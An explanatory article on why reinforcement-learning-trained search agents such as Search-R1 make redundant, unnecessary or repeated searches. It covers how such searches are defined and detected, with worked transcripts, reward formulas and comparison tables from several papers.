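# Redundant and unnecessary searches by AI agents trained with reinforcement learning

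## What is a search agent, and how is it trained to search?

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, read the results, and then search again or answer. Since early 2025 researchers have trained such agents by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Agents trained this way answer many more questions correctly than similar models without search, but they also run unnecessary searches, collectively called over-search. They look up facts that the model could have produced from memory, keep searching after they have found the answer, or send nearly the same query twice.

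Developers give language models search because a model's memory is an unreliable source of facts. Its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its own weights, stays fixed once training ends, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists outdated knowledge among the causes of invented answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews research finding that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that appear less often in their training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the basic training objective favours a plausible continuation over a true one, so a model that lacks the answer still produces a confident one. OpenAI found that browsing cut the hallucination rate of its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy in long answers.

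### Fixed retrieval and search agents

The older way to connect a model to a search engine is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In its basic form, software sends the user's question to the search engine once and adds the top passages to the prompt, and the model then answers. Every question gets one search, even if it needs none or several. This fails when one search depends on the result of another. For example, a model can't search for a company's headquarters until it knows which company the question is about.

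In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, and their number isn't fixed in advance. The model has to learn when to start searching and when to stop, and over-search happens when it gets either decision wrong. Researchers first tried to produce this behaviour by prompting models or training them to imitate worked examples. Good examples of search are expensive to collect, but reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers.

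### One Search-R1 trajectory, step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built Search-R1, the standard small search agent, from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They mainly used the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a question, including all the reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer.

Each trajectory starts with the same short prompt, which instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, call the search engine if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. Jin and colleagues deliberately limited the prompt to matters of format so they could observe what the model would learn without steering. However, the prompt also includes the sentence "You can search as many times as you want," which is not quite neutral because it gives permission without mentioning any downside.

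One of their published examples asks where the company that distributed the rapper XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" has its base. It runs as follows:

1. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs to find the distributor) and then a query, which it places between a pair of search tags.
2. The closing search tag makes the surrounding software pause the model. The software sends the query to a retriever, which looks through a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the top three passages into the trajectory between another pair of tags. The passage shown in the example concerns a mixtape called "Revenge", a 2017 release by Empire Distribution.
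3. The model resumes with this text in view. It names Empire Distribution as the company, notes that it still needs a location, and sends a second query for that. The new passage places the headquarters in San Francisco.
4. The model writes that it can now answer, and puts "San Francisco, California" between answer tags. The closing answer tag ends the trajectory.

If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink, and the failed attempt counts toward the limit of four actions given in the paper's appendix. So although the model is told it can search "as many times as you want", in practice it seems to get at most four searches plus a final answer. Two of the example transcripts do this, but the published pseudocode, read literally, would end a trajectory after the fourth search without an answer.

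### What the reward counts

After the trajectory ends, a simple rule compares the final answer with the reference answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up by the same first author, write the rule out:

r = 1 if the predicted answer equals the reference answer, and r = 0 otherwise.

The score depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on how many searches the model made, how relevant they were, or whether it needed them. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model searched four times or not at all. The answer must also match the reference answer strictly. In one transcript, the agent found the right passage about a rock band's debut album but scored 0 because it gave the album's official title and the reference answer was its nickname.

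The reward still shapes searching, but only indirectly, through the effect of searches on answers. In the follow-up study, an agent trained with a search engine that returned random noise learned to avoid searching altogether. An agent trained with a weak keyword-based engine searched often and inefficiently.

The alternative is a process reward, which also scores individual steps of the trajectory. The follow-up tested one that gave partial credit for a wrong final answer if the agent had retrieved a passage containing the correct answer. This did not help much, and with the 7-billion-parameter model and the study's default training method, average accuracy fell from 43.4% to 41.9%.

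### From reward to training update

The training algorithm converts a trajectory's reward into an advantage, which is how much better or worse the trajectory scored than some baseline. It then uses the advantage to update the model, making certain outputs more or less likely.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, gets the baseline from a second trained model that predicts the expected reward, and it limits how far a single update can move the agent. This second model is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid that expense. GRPO samples a group of trajectories for the same question and compares them with one another. For trajectory i, with r standing for all the rewards in the group, the advantage is

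Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

that is, the trajectory's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Search-R1's GRPO runs use groups of five trajectories. If three of the five answer correctly, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct trajectory gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the correct trajectories and lowers it for the wrong ones. If only one of the five is correct, it gets an advantage of +2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes and rare failures, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm has no better or worse trajectory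 to learn from. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.

With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a trajectory receives the same advantage, so training makes the reasoning, the queries and the final answer all more likely or all less likely.

The model did not write the retrieved text in the trajectory, and an update that covered this text would train the model to imitate or avoid Wikipedia passages. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens, which means leaving them out of the training loss, but keeps the queries, which the model did write. The 7-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without it.

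### Seven datasets and the headline result

Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on seven question-answering datasets that recur throughout this literature. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA consist mostly of single-fact questions, which one good passage is enough to answer. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are multi-hop, meaning that each answer requires combining several facts. Bamboogle has only 125 hand-written questions, so a single question moves its score by 0.8 points. Search-R1 was trained only on NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five datasets also test whether its behaviour transfers to new kinds of question.

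The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models. "Trained, no search" is a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine.

| Dataset | Type | Untrained, no search | Trained, no search | Plain retrieval | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | single-fact | 13.4 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | single-fact | 40.8 | 53.9 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
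| PopQA | single-fact | 14.0 | 20.2 | 39.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | 18.3 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | 25.0 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | 12.0 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 43.2 |
| Average | | 18.1 | 27.6 | 30.4 | 43.1 |

The headline claim in 2025 was a 41% relative improvement over plain retrieval, with the average score rising about 13 points, from 30.4% to 43.1%. Part of that rise comes from the training itself, because the plain-retrieval model had no such training. A comparison with the model trained without search is a fairer test of what search contributes, and that gap is larger, at more than 15 points. On TriviaQA, the model trained without search gets 54% of questions right and search adds only ten points, so a model of this size can probably answer many of the questions unaided.

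PPO also produced the best result at 7 billion parameters. The same base model averaged 35.0% when trained with GRPO, and Jin and colleagues saw GRPO's rewards collapse in some long runs. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, however, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO (39.6% against 38.5%). All of these models are small by current standards, and their scores are useful mainly as a baseline for experiments on search behaviour.

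Two similar systems appeared at about the same time. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model in two stages. The first stage ignored whether the answer was right and gave a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. This directly encouraged the model to search, though eight searches (the maximum) earned no more than one. The second stage dropped the search reward and instead rewarded word overlap with the reference answer, with a penalty for bad formatting. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and trained on MuSiQue alone. It also rewarded word overlap, and gave a small reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Neither system penalized extra searches.

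ReSearch also indicates roughly how much exact match undercounts correct answers. Its 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned agent scored 43.5% on HotpotQA by exact match and 63.6% when a language model judged the same answers by meaning.

### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents, such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, run the same loop of reasoning and searching at a much larger scale. They answer questions whose evidence is spread across many documents, and some write a full report instead of a short answer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six of these agents with a limit of 128 turns and found medians of 14 to 33 searches per question, compared with Search-R1's limit of four. Their tools also differ from Search-R1's. For example, the agent in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind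 Team, 2026) can search the live web, extract information from whole pages and run code, for up to 300 turns on the hardest browsing tests. To fit all this into memory, it keeps its full record of thoughts and actions but only the five most recent tool results, so it can still see an old query when it can no longer see what that query returned.

Their prompts can differ too. The prompt in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells the agent to give its final answer when it has enough evidence. Unlike Search-R1's prompt, it doesn't tell the agent that it can search as many times as it wants.

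The difference in training matters most for explaining over-search. Search-R1 learned to search from its reward alone. MiroThinker-1.7 goes through three earlier stages, including one in which it imitates expert trajectories, before a final stage of GRPO. The reward in that last stage is correctness minus a penalty for bad formatting, so it doesn't penalize extra searches either. But if such an agent searches too much, the cause may be the examples it imitated rather than the reward. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, describes explicit budgets for tool calls and tokens during training, along with a cache that reuses the results of identical queries to save money.

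Results from small agents do not necessarily apply to these systems. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed document collection, the best 7-billion-parameter agent in *CAFE* (2026) scored 7.7%, while the six agents that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 38.0% and 74.1%. *CAFE* counted exact matches, whereas a language model judged the answers of the other six agents. This difference in scoring exaggerates the gap but probably does not explain most of it.

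## Which searches count as needless, and how are they detected?

Before counting needless searches, researchers have to decide what makes a search needless. A search can fit one or more of these definitions:

- An unnecessary search looks up something the model could have answered from its parametric knowledge.
- A redundant search comes after the trajectory already contains enough evidence for the answer.
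- A repeated search uses a query identical or nearly identical to an earlier one in the same trajectory.

All three are forms of over-search. The opposite mistake is under-search, where the model answers from memory, wrongly, although it needed to search.

The definitions overlap. Suppose an agent reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then searches for the capital of Australia. The search is redundant because the answer is already in the trajectory, and almost certainly unnecessary because nearly every language model knows it. If the agent has already sent the same query, the search is also repeated.

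The transcript alone can only show whether a search was repeated. Whether a search was unnecessary depends on what information the model has stored, so the same query can be unnecessary for a large model and essential for a small one. A model's search boundary separates the questions it can answer without search from those it can't. The amount of evidence needed also varies between models. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models of three sizes answer the Bamboogle questions after different numbers of searches. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with two searches and the 14-billion-parameter model with three, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the largest number they tried.

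### What different papers mean by the same words

Researchers use "redundant" and "over-search" in conflicting senses, so two papers that report similar figures may have counted different things. Sun and colleagues use "over-searching" to mean continuing to search after the agent could already have answered correctly, which is redundant search. But they also call an action "non-redundant" if it doesn't retrieve information the agent has already seen, which uses "redundant" to mean repetitive.

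*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-search as retrieving something that the agent could have worked out from memory or from its earlier steps, which covers both unnecessary and redundant searches. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, calls a search "redundant" if the model could have answered the query from memory, which is an unnecessary search as defined above. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unnecessary from redundant search as above, but its formula for redundant search also tests memory.

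*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition, which includes searches on questions that have no answer. One example is the question of who will be president of the United States in 2075. No search can help, and the right response is that nobody knows. If the model could have given that response without searching, the search was also unnecessary in the narrower sense. The datasets used to test Search-R1 supply a reference answer for every question, so findings about unanswerable questions don't carry over to them directly.

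### The "Curious" question: searching for an answer already found

The appendix to the Search-R1 paper contains transcripts that show the definitions at work. One question asks in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. The agent made three searches:

1. It searched for "Curious fragrance information" and received a passage that names Britney Spears.
2. It searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and received a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi.
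3. It searched for "McComb, Mississippi location" and received a passage that describes McComb as a city in Pike County, Mississippi.

It then answered "McComb, Mississippi", which is correct.

The search about the fragrance was probably needed. Jin and colleagues also show that a model trained without a search engine incorrectly answered Beyoncé and Houston, but one attempt by a differently trained model is weak evidence of what the search agent could answer without searching. The search for Spears's birthplace is harder to classify. It was neither redundant nor repeated, but a 7-billion-parameter model may well be able to name Britney Spears's birthplace without searching, and we can't tell from the transcript whether this one could.

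The search for McComb's location is clearly redundant, because the agent already had the full answer. It had written in its reasoning that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then that it needed to find out which city and state that is. The search is also almost certainly unnecessary, since the query contains the city and the state. It is not a repeated search, because no earlier query resembles it.

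Jin and colleagues interpret this search as self-verification. They agree that the agent had enough information after two searches, but say the extra one reinforced its confidence. In its reasoning just before the query, the agent treats the location as still unknown and doesn't mention checking anything, which doesn't fit this interpretation well. It writes that it needs to confirm the state, "which I already know from the previous search", only after the result arrives. A simpler explanation is that the agent failed to recognise that it had finished. One transcript isn't enough to settle this, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted.

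### The Cochran and Teal question: one query sent twice

Another question is about a film with two stars: Steve Cochran and the actor known as Sheriff Roy Coffee from the television western "Bonanza". It asks for the film's director, and the reference answer is Louis King. The agent made four searches:

1. It used the whole question as a query and learned that Ray Teal played the sheriff.
2. It searched for "film that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal". The printed passage lists several of Cochran's films without mentioning Teal.
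3. It sent the same query again, word for word, and received the same passage.
4. It searched for a film "directed by Sam Peckinpah" with both actors and received a passage about Peckinpah.

It then answered "Sam Peckinpah". None of the printed passages mentions him before the agent put his name into a query, so the name probably came from the model's memory or from a guess. (The transcripts print only one passage per search, and the agent received three.)

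The second copy of the Cochran and Teal query counts only as a repeated search. It wasn't redundant, because the agent had not yet found the film, or unnecessary, because the model evidently couldn't name the film from memory. But it couldn't help, since the retriever searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and returned the same text. It also used up one of the agent's four actions, and a search for Ray Teal's films would have been a better use of that action.

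The Peckinpah search doesn't meet any of the definitions, because the agent needed information it didn't have. The search failed because the agent looked in the wrong place, and a count of over-search should leave out such failures.

Repetition can also be less obvious. In another of the transcripts, the agent compared the ages of Jed Hoyer and John William Henry II. It searched for both names together and later for "Jed Hoyer birth year", and both queries returned the same printed passage about Hoyer, which doesn't give his birth date. Comparing the wording of the queries would probably class them as separate searches, but comparing their results would count the later one as a repeat. Sun and colleagues compare results during training, and treat a step as invalid if it retrieves information the agent has already seen. The threshold for calling two queries nearly identical matters most for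 deep-research agents, which can send dozens of queries.

### Removing the search and asking the model again

Testing whether a search was unnecessary requires determining what the model would have answered without it. Wu and colleagues define a search step at time t as some reasoning, a query and the retrieved text, which together lead to an intermediate answer aₜ. They count the step as over-search if the agent could have derived aₜ from its internal knowledge and the steps before t.

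Their test works as follows:

1. A separate language model, QwQ-32B, splits the transcript into steps and identifies those that contain a search.
2. For each search step, the researchers keep everything the agent produced up to and including its reasoning in that step. They discard the query's results and everything after them.
3. They append a sentence in the agent's voice that begins "I will use my own knowledge to answer this query".
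4. The same agent continues from there without searching.
5. QwQ-32B judges whether the new answer is equivalent to the one the agent gave after its search.

The over-search rate is then

over-search rate = (search steps where the two answers match) / (all search steps).

On a literal reading of the description, the retained text ends just before the query, so the model has to infer from its own reasoning what "this query" refers to. This is usually easy because agents tend to state what they are about to look up.

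Because the model still sees its earlier steps, the test detects redundant searches as well as unnecessary ones. The search for McComb's location would almost certainly give a match, since the retained reasoning already names the town and the state, while the search for Spears's birthplace would give one only if the model remembered the fact. Both matches would raise the same rate, so the rate can't show whether an agent is ignoring its memory or what it has just read.

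To detect under-search, Wu and colleagues examine the steps where the agent did not search. A stronger model, GPT-4o, answers the same sub-question, and the step counts as under-search if the agent's answer differs from GPT-4o's. This assumes that a search would have fixed the error. An agent that had the right facts but compared two dates incorrectly would also count as under-searching.

### HiPRAG: the query as a standalone question

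In *HiPRAG*, Wu and colleagues argue that the earlier procedure can produce unnatural, low-quality answers because the added sentence can clash with the agent's own reasoning. The agent has often just written that it needs to search. Regenerating text from the end of a long trajectory is also slow, which matters if the test has to run thousands of times during training.

Their replacement begins with a stricter output format. The agent must divide its work into marked steps, each containing its reasoning, a query and results if it searched, and a conclusion. Ordinary software can then separate the steps without help from another language model. For each search step, the test takes the query qᵢ, gives it to the agent as a question on its own, and records the answer oᵢ′. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini in the main experiments, decides whether oᵢ′ is equivalent to the step's original conclusion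 oᵢ. If it is, the search counts as over-search. Across a test set,

OSR = (search steps that count as over-search) / (all search steps),

USR = (non-search steps that count as under-search) / (all non-search steps).

The over-search rate is abbreviated OSR, and the under-search rate USR. To detect under-search, GPT-5 mini checks whether a step's content is factually correct and whether its conclusion follows from its reasoning.

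Removing the context makes the test quicker and cleaner, but also narrower. If the agent reads an obscure date in one passage and then searches for the same date again, the second search is redundant. But the model can't produce the date when asked in isolation, so the answers differ and the test counts the search as justified. HiPRAG's rate therefore measures unnecessary search, and it includes a redundant or repeated search only if the model also knew the answer from memory.

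A case study in the same paper shows what the comparison may miss. The question asks for the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)", so it already names the performer. An agent trained without HiPRAG's extra reward overlooked this and asked the search engine who performed "Slow Down", then sent almost the same query again. The results named three other artists, and the agent looked up each one's birthplace and gave all three in its answer. Wu and colleagues describe all five searches as unnecessary, but they report a match only for the last, about Selena Gomez's birthplace. The model did know that fact, but the more serious problem was that Gomez had nothing to do with the question. As a standalone question, "who performed Slow Down?" has several right answers, so the comparison may well miss that the agent had no reason to ask it.

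Failed searches also tend to lower the rate. They count in the denominator but seldom in the numerator, because the model can't match from memory an answer that it doesn't have. An agent with 2 over-searches among 10 searches has a rate of 20%. If it makes 10 more searches that fail, and none counts as an over-search, the rate falls to 10% even though the agent has become more wasteful.

### SAAS: one ratio for questions, another for steps

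Tang and colleagues use two ratios. The question-level over-search ratio (QOR) looks only at D_para, the set of questions that the model can answer correctly without search:

QOR = Σ oᵢ / |D_para|,

where oᵢ is 1 if the agent searched at all on question i, and 0 if it didn't. If a model can answer 40 test questions from memory and searches on 30 of them, its QOR is 75%. One search on a question counts the same as five. Unlike the tests based on matching answers, this ratio uses reference answers, so agreement on a wrong answer can't put a question into D_para.

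The step-level over-search ratio (SOR) covers all questions and counts individual searches:

SOR = Σᵢ Σₛ oₛ / Σᵢ |Sᵢ|,

where Sᵢ is the set of queries in the trajectory for question i, and oₛ is 1 if the model's own answer to query s is consistent with the retrieved documents. Tang and colleagues present this as the proportion of redundant searches and credit the method to *HiPRAG*. But the formula contains nothing about earlier steps. It compares the model's answer with what the search returned, so what it detects is unnecessary search at the level of a single query. Elsewhere in the same paper they define the redundant search ratio differently, as the share of searches made after the agent has already collected sufficient evidence. An agent could score well on one of these and badly on the other.

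In training, SAAS needs a rule for deciding which questions the model knows. The agent attempts each question four times with search disabled and four times with it enabled. Let n_d and n_e be the numbers of correct answers in the two groups. The question then gets one of three labels:

- "No search" if n_d is at least 2.
- "Need search" if n_d is 0 and n_e is at least 1.
- "Undetermined" in every other case, for example if exactly one of the attempts without search is correct.

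### Testing whether the evidence was already enough

For redundant search in the strict sense, the most direct test comes from Sun and colleagues. After every search they stop the agent and have it answer the original question from everything it has gathered so far. The earliest step at which this intermediate answer matches the reference answer is

t_c = min { t : EM(aₜ, a_gold) = 1 },

where EM is exact match, aₜ is the intermediate answer after search t, and a_gold is the reference answer. Every search after t_c counts as over-search. In the "Curious" trajectory, t_c would almost certainly be the search for Spears's birthplace (or the one before it, if the model remembered the birthplace), which leaves the search for McComb's location as over-search.

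This test checks correctness and takes earlier evidence into account, but it can't detect an unnecessary first search, because the agent gives its first intermediate answer only after that search. Agents trained with this signal still averaged between 1.03 and 1.09 searches per question on the single-fact datasets. Exact match can also place t_c too late if the agent gives the right answer in different words.

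SAAS handles redundancy in training by comparing attempts with one another. For a question labelled "need search", it finds the correct attempt with the fewest searches,

N_min = min { Nⱼ : attempt j is correct },

where Nⱼ is the number of searches in attempt j of the search-enabled group. An attempt with Nᵢ searches then has max(0, Nᵢ − N_min) excess searches. This gives a number of excess searches but doesn't identify which ones they were.

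A cruder comparison uses the number of reasoning steps, or hops, that a dataset's creators assigned to each question. Wu and colleagues treat more searches than hops as a sign of over-search. The hop count doesn't reflect what the model knows or whether its searches worked, and most of the Search-R1 attempts that exceeded it ended in wrong answers. Many of the extra searches may have been retries after a poor result.

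| Test | Basis for comparison | Uses the reference answer? | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search Wisely* | Answers with and without the search, earlier steps kept | No | Unnecessary and redundant searches, combined |
| *HiPRAG* | Step's conclusion and a standalone answer to its query | No | Unnecessary searches |
| SAAS, question level | Whether the agent searched on a question it can answer unaided | Yes | Questions with any unnecessary search |
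| SAAS, step level | Model's own answer to the query and the retrieved documents | No | Unnecessary searches |
| SAAS, fewest searches | Search counts of correct attempts | Yes | Number of excess searches |
| *AutoSearch* | Intermediate answer after each search | Yes | Redundant searches |

### Two matching answers can both be wrong

In the main text of *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues describe the steps they counted as ones the agent could have answered correctly without searching. But the procedure in their appendix only checks whether the model gives equivalent answers with and without the search, not whether either answer is correct. HiPRAG's judge has the same limitation, as its instructions mention only whether two statements mean the same thing.

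If a model holds a false belief, searches, gets an unhelpful passage and repeats the belief, it gives the same answer with and without the search. The *Search Wisely* test counts this as an over-search, as though the model had known the fact. The repeated Cochran and Teal query could produce this result. After repeating the search, the agent concluded only that Cochran had starred in several films, and it would probably have concluded the same without it, because it had just read the same passage. The repeated search was pointless, but the agent didn't know the answer and needed a better query rather than more trust in its memory.

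Wu and colleagues audited HiPRAG's detector by hand. Across the steps of 200 trajectories, its over-search decisions agreed with human labels 98.3% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach here because over-search is rare by HiPRAG's own measure, with average rates in single digits. If the true rate were 5%, a detector that never reported over-search would be right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 search steps, 50 would be over-searches and the real detector would make 17 errors, so it could miss up to about a third of the over-searches. The paper doesn't give separate figures for misses and false alarms, or explain how the labellers determined what the model could have answered unaided. If they read the same pairs of answers as the judge did, the audit confirms that the judge compares answers well, but doesn't establish whether the searches were needless.

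Published rates are also hard to compare across papers. The original HiPRAG paper reports an over-search rate of 2.3% for its best 7-billion-parameter agent. Tang and colleagues measured 19.5% for a HiPRAG agent of that size, using a ratio they say follows the same method. The agents may not have been equivalent, since on TriviaQA Tang and colleagues counted 2.04 searches per question for HiPRAG, whereas Sun and colleagues counted 0.97. The difference in over-search rates may therefore come from the test, the agent or both, so methods can be ranked safely only within a single paper.

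### Lucky guesses

A model can match the reference answer by guessing. For example, the question about Hoyer and Henry asks which man is older. A model that picks at random has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt and a 69% chance (11/16) of being right at least twice in four attempts, so SAAS would usually label this question "no search" even for a model that knows nothing about either man.

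Open questions are harder to guess, but a model that gives the right answer 30% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing the same threshold of at least two correct answers out of four. Requiring all four to be correct would nearly eliminate such cases, but a model that is right 80% of the time would then pass only 41% of the time. Tang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to four when training a 3-billion-parameter agent, and average accuracy was highest at two (45.8%, against 43.0% to 43.7% for the others). This supports two as a training setting but doesn't show that two correct answers out of four separate knowledge from guessing.

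Tests that rely on a single new answer are even noisier for any one search. Much of this noise cancels out when averaged over thousands of searches, so the rate of needless searches can be informative even if many individual labels are wrong. But a training method that rewards or penalises individual steps has to use those labels one at a time.

N_min is sensitive to luck because a single lucky attempt can set it. Suppose two attempts answer a question correctly after three searches each, and a third searches once and guesses correctly. N_min is then 1, so two searches in each of the first two attempts count as excess. If an attempt in the search-enabled group happens to answer correctly without searching, N_min is 0 and every search on that question counts as excess. The opposite error occurs when only one attempt succeeds, because its own search count becomes N_min and none of its searches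 count as excess, however many it made.

### Hindsight and the problem of verification

All the tests that measure more than repetition use information the agent didn't have when it decided to search, whether that is what the search returned, the reference answer, or how other attempts turned out. A sensible decision to search can therefore look needless afterwards. Suppose a model remembers a certain type of fact correctly four times out of five and can't tell which of its memories are wrong. If it always searches, and the search engine is reliable, it will get every answer right, but a perfect test would classify 80% of those searches as unnecessary. Dropping all the searches would cut accuracy to 80%, and the model has no way to drop only the needless ones.

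Xie and colleagues consider individual cases too difficult to judge because a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, or switch between right and wrong answers as noisy results come in. They therefore measure average correctness over a whole dataset as the number of searches grows, and infer over-search where correctness stops improving while resource use continues to rise. Their metric, Tokens Per Correctness, measures resource use per correct response. This method avoids labelling individual searches, but an unchanged average can hide searches that correct some answers and spoil others.

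Searches that verify an answer are the hardest to judge. They are redundant by definition if the evidence was already sufficient, yet checking is reasonable when passages can be misleading or out of date. A useful test is whether any result the search could plausibly have returned would have changed the answer. The search for McComb's location does poorly on this test, because an article about the town could confirm that it is in Mississippi but was unlikely to expose a mistake about where Spears was born or who launched the perfume. A search for a second account of Spears's birthplace could have exposed a mistake about where she was born. Even that check has limited value in Search-R1, because every passage comes from the same copy of Wikipedia and the second account may well come from the same article as the first.

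Another transcript contains a search that is harder to classify. The question asks which of two people was a pianist, Maro Ajemian or Richard C. Sarafian. The agent's first search showed that Ajemian was. It then searched for Sarafian and found that he was a film and television director. Since the question implies that only one of them was a pianist, the agent could have answered after the first search. But the question could have been wrong, and the second search would have shown whether Sarafian was a pianist too. Whether that search was needless depends on how far the agent should trust the question.

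The published tests don't make this distinction. Under the *AutoSearch* rule, an agent that guesses correctly from weak evidence and then searches again to confirm its guess has over-searched. If the guess had been wrong and the same search had corrected it, the search would have counted as useful, even though the agent was equally uncertain in both cases. It would be fairer to restart the agent many times from the same point, with and without a further search, and compare how often it answers correctly. SAAS makes a similar comparison for whole questions, with four attempts in each condition. Doing this for every search in a trajectory would take far more compute, and none of these papers attempts it.

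## How often do trained agents search for what they already know?

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues tested two trained agents with 7 billion parameters, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on four multi-hop datasets (2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). For 20.2% of its searches, R1-Searcher gave an equivalent answer when it had to answer without searching. The figure for Search-R1 was 27.7%. These figures combine unnecessary and redundant searches, and they may be too high because two matching answers can both be wrong.

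Wu and colleagues then grouped the questions by how many searches the agent had made, up to seven. Over-search persisted across the groups, so it isn't limited to long trajectories in which the agent loses track of its evidence.

The same agents also under-searched. In steps without a search, R1-Searcher's conclusion disagreed with GPT-4o's 63% of the time, and Search-R1's disagreed 33.98% of the time. R1-Searcher's error rate was highest, above 72%, on questions where it never searched. Search-R1's error rate reached 48.7% on questions where it searched four times, perhaps because those questions were harder. After Wu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent further with GRPO and the original reward, it had an over-search rate of 21.1% and an under-search rate of 42.0%.

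The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show which mistake is more common. If an agent searches at nearly every step, a high error rate in its few non-search steps may affect few questions. R1-Searcher over-searched less than Search-R1 but made more errors when it didn't search. This looks like a trade-off, but two agents are too few to establish one.

### More searches than hops

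On MuSiQue and Bamboogle, Wu and colleagues also compared the number of searches with each question's hop count. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Agent (7B) | Dataset | Fewer searches than hops | Same number | More searches than hops | Correct, same number | Correct, more searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | MuSiQue | 21.8% | 67.6% | 10.6% | 32% | 17% |
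| R1-Searcher | Bamboogle | 0% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 44% | 50% |
| Search-R1 | MuSiQue | 8.8% | 40.0% | 51.2% | 31% | 17% |
| Search-R1 | Bamboogle | 2.4% | 56.8% | 40.8% | 51% | 29% |

Search-R1 exceeded the hop count about five times as often as R1-Searcher, yet its over-search rate was only about 1.4 times as high. If most of its extra searches had been needless, the over-search rates should have been further apart. Search-R1's lower accuracy when it exceeded the hop count also points to retries after failed searches. (The 50% for R1-Searcher on Bamboogle represents only four correct answers out of eight.)

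### Four agents compared by question and by search

Tang and colleagues compared Search-R1 with three other agents, all built on the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses no reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question once with search and once without, and then learns to imitate the attempts that were correct.
- StepSearch uses reinforcement learning to plan what to retrieve at each step.
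- HiPRAG adds a bonus for avoiding both over-search and under-search.

The first number in each cell is the question-level ratio, the percentage of questions answerable from memory on which the agent searched anyway. The second is the step-level ratio, the percentage of all searches whose query the model could have answered itself.

| Dataset | RFT | Search-R1 | StepSearch | HiPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
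| TriviaQA | 40.9 / 22.8 | 91.2 / 37.8 | 99.8 / 37.2 | 100 / 30.8 |
| PopQA | 59.3 / 7.6 | 94.2 / 12.6 | 99.9 / 15.5 | 100 / 12.4 |
| NQ | 61.2 / 15.6 | 97.9 / 24.1 | 99.8 / 26.8 | 100 / 21.2 |
| HotpotQA | 40.0 / 12.6 | 81.2 / 14.8 | 99.9 / 20.0 | 100 / 15.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.0 / 5.8 | 75.5 / 4.8 | 100 / 6.8 | 100 / 4.2 |
| MuSiQue | 79.7 / 12.7 | 75.0 / 12.7 | 100 / 19.9 | 100 / 15.1 |
| Bamboogle | 44.4 / 26.5 | 64.3 / 25.2 | 100 / 43.7 | 100 / 36.9 |
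| Average | 52.5 / 14.8 | 82.8 / 18.9 | 99.9 / 24.3 | 100 / 19.5 |

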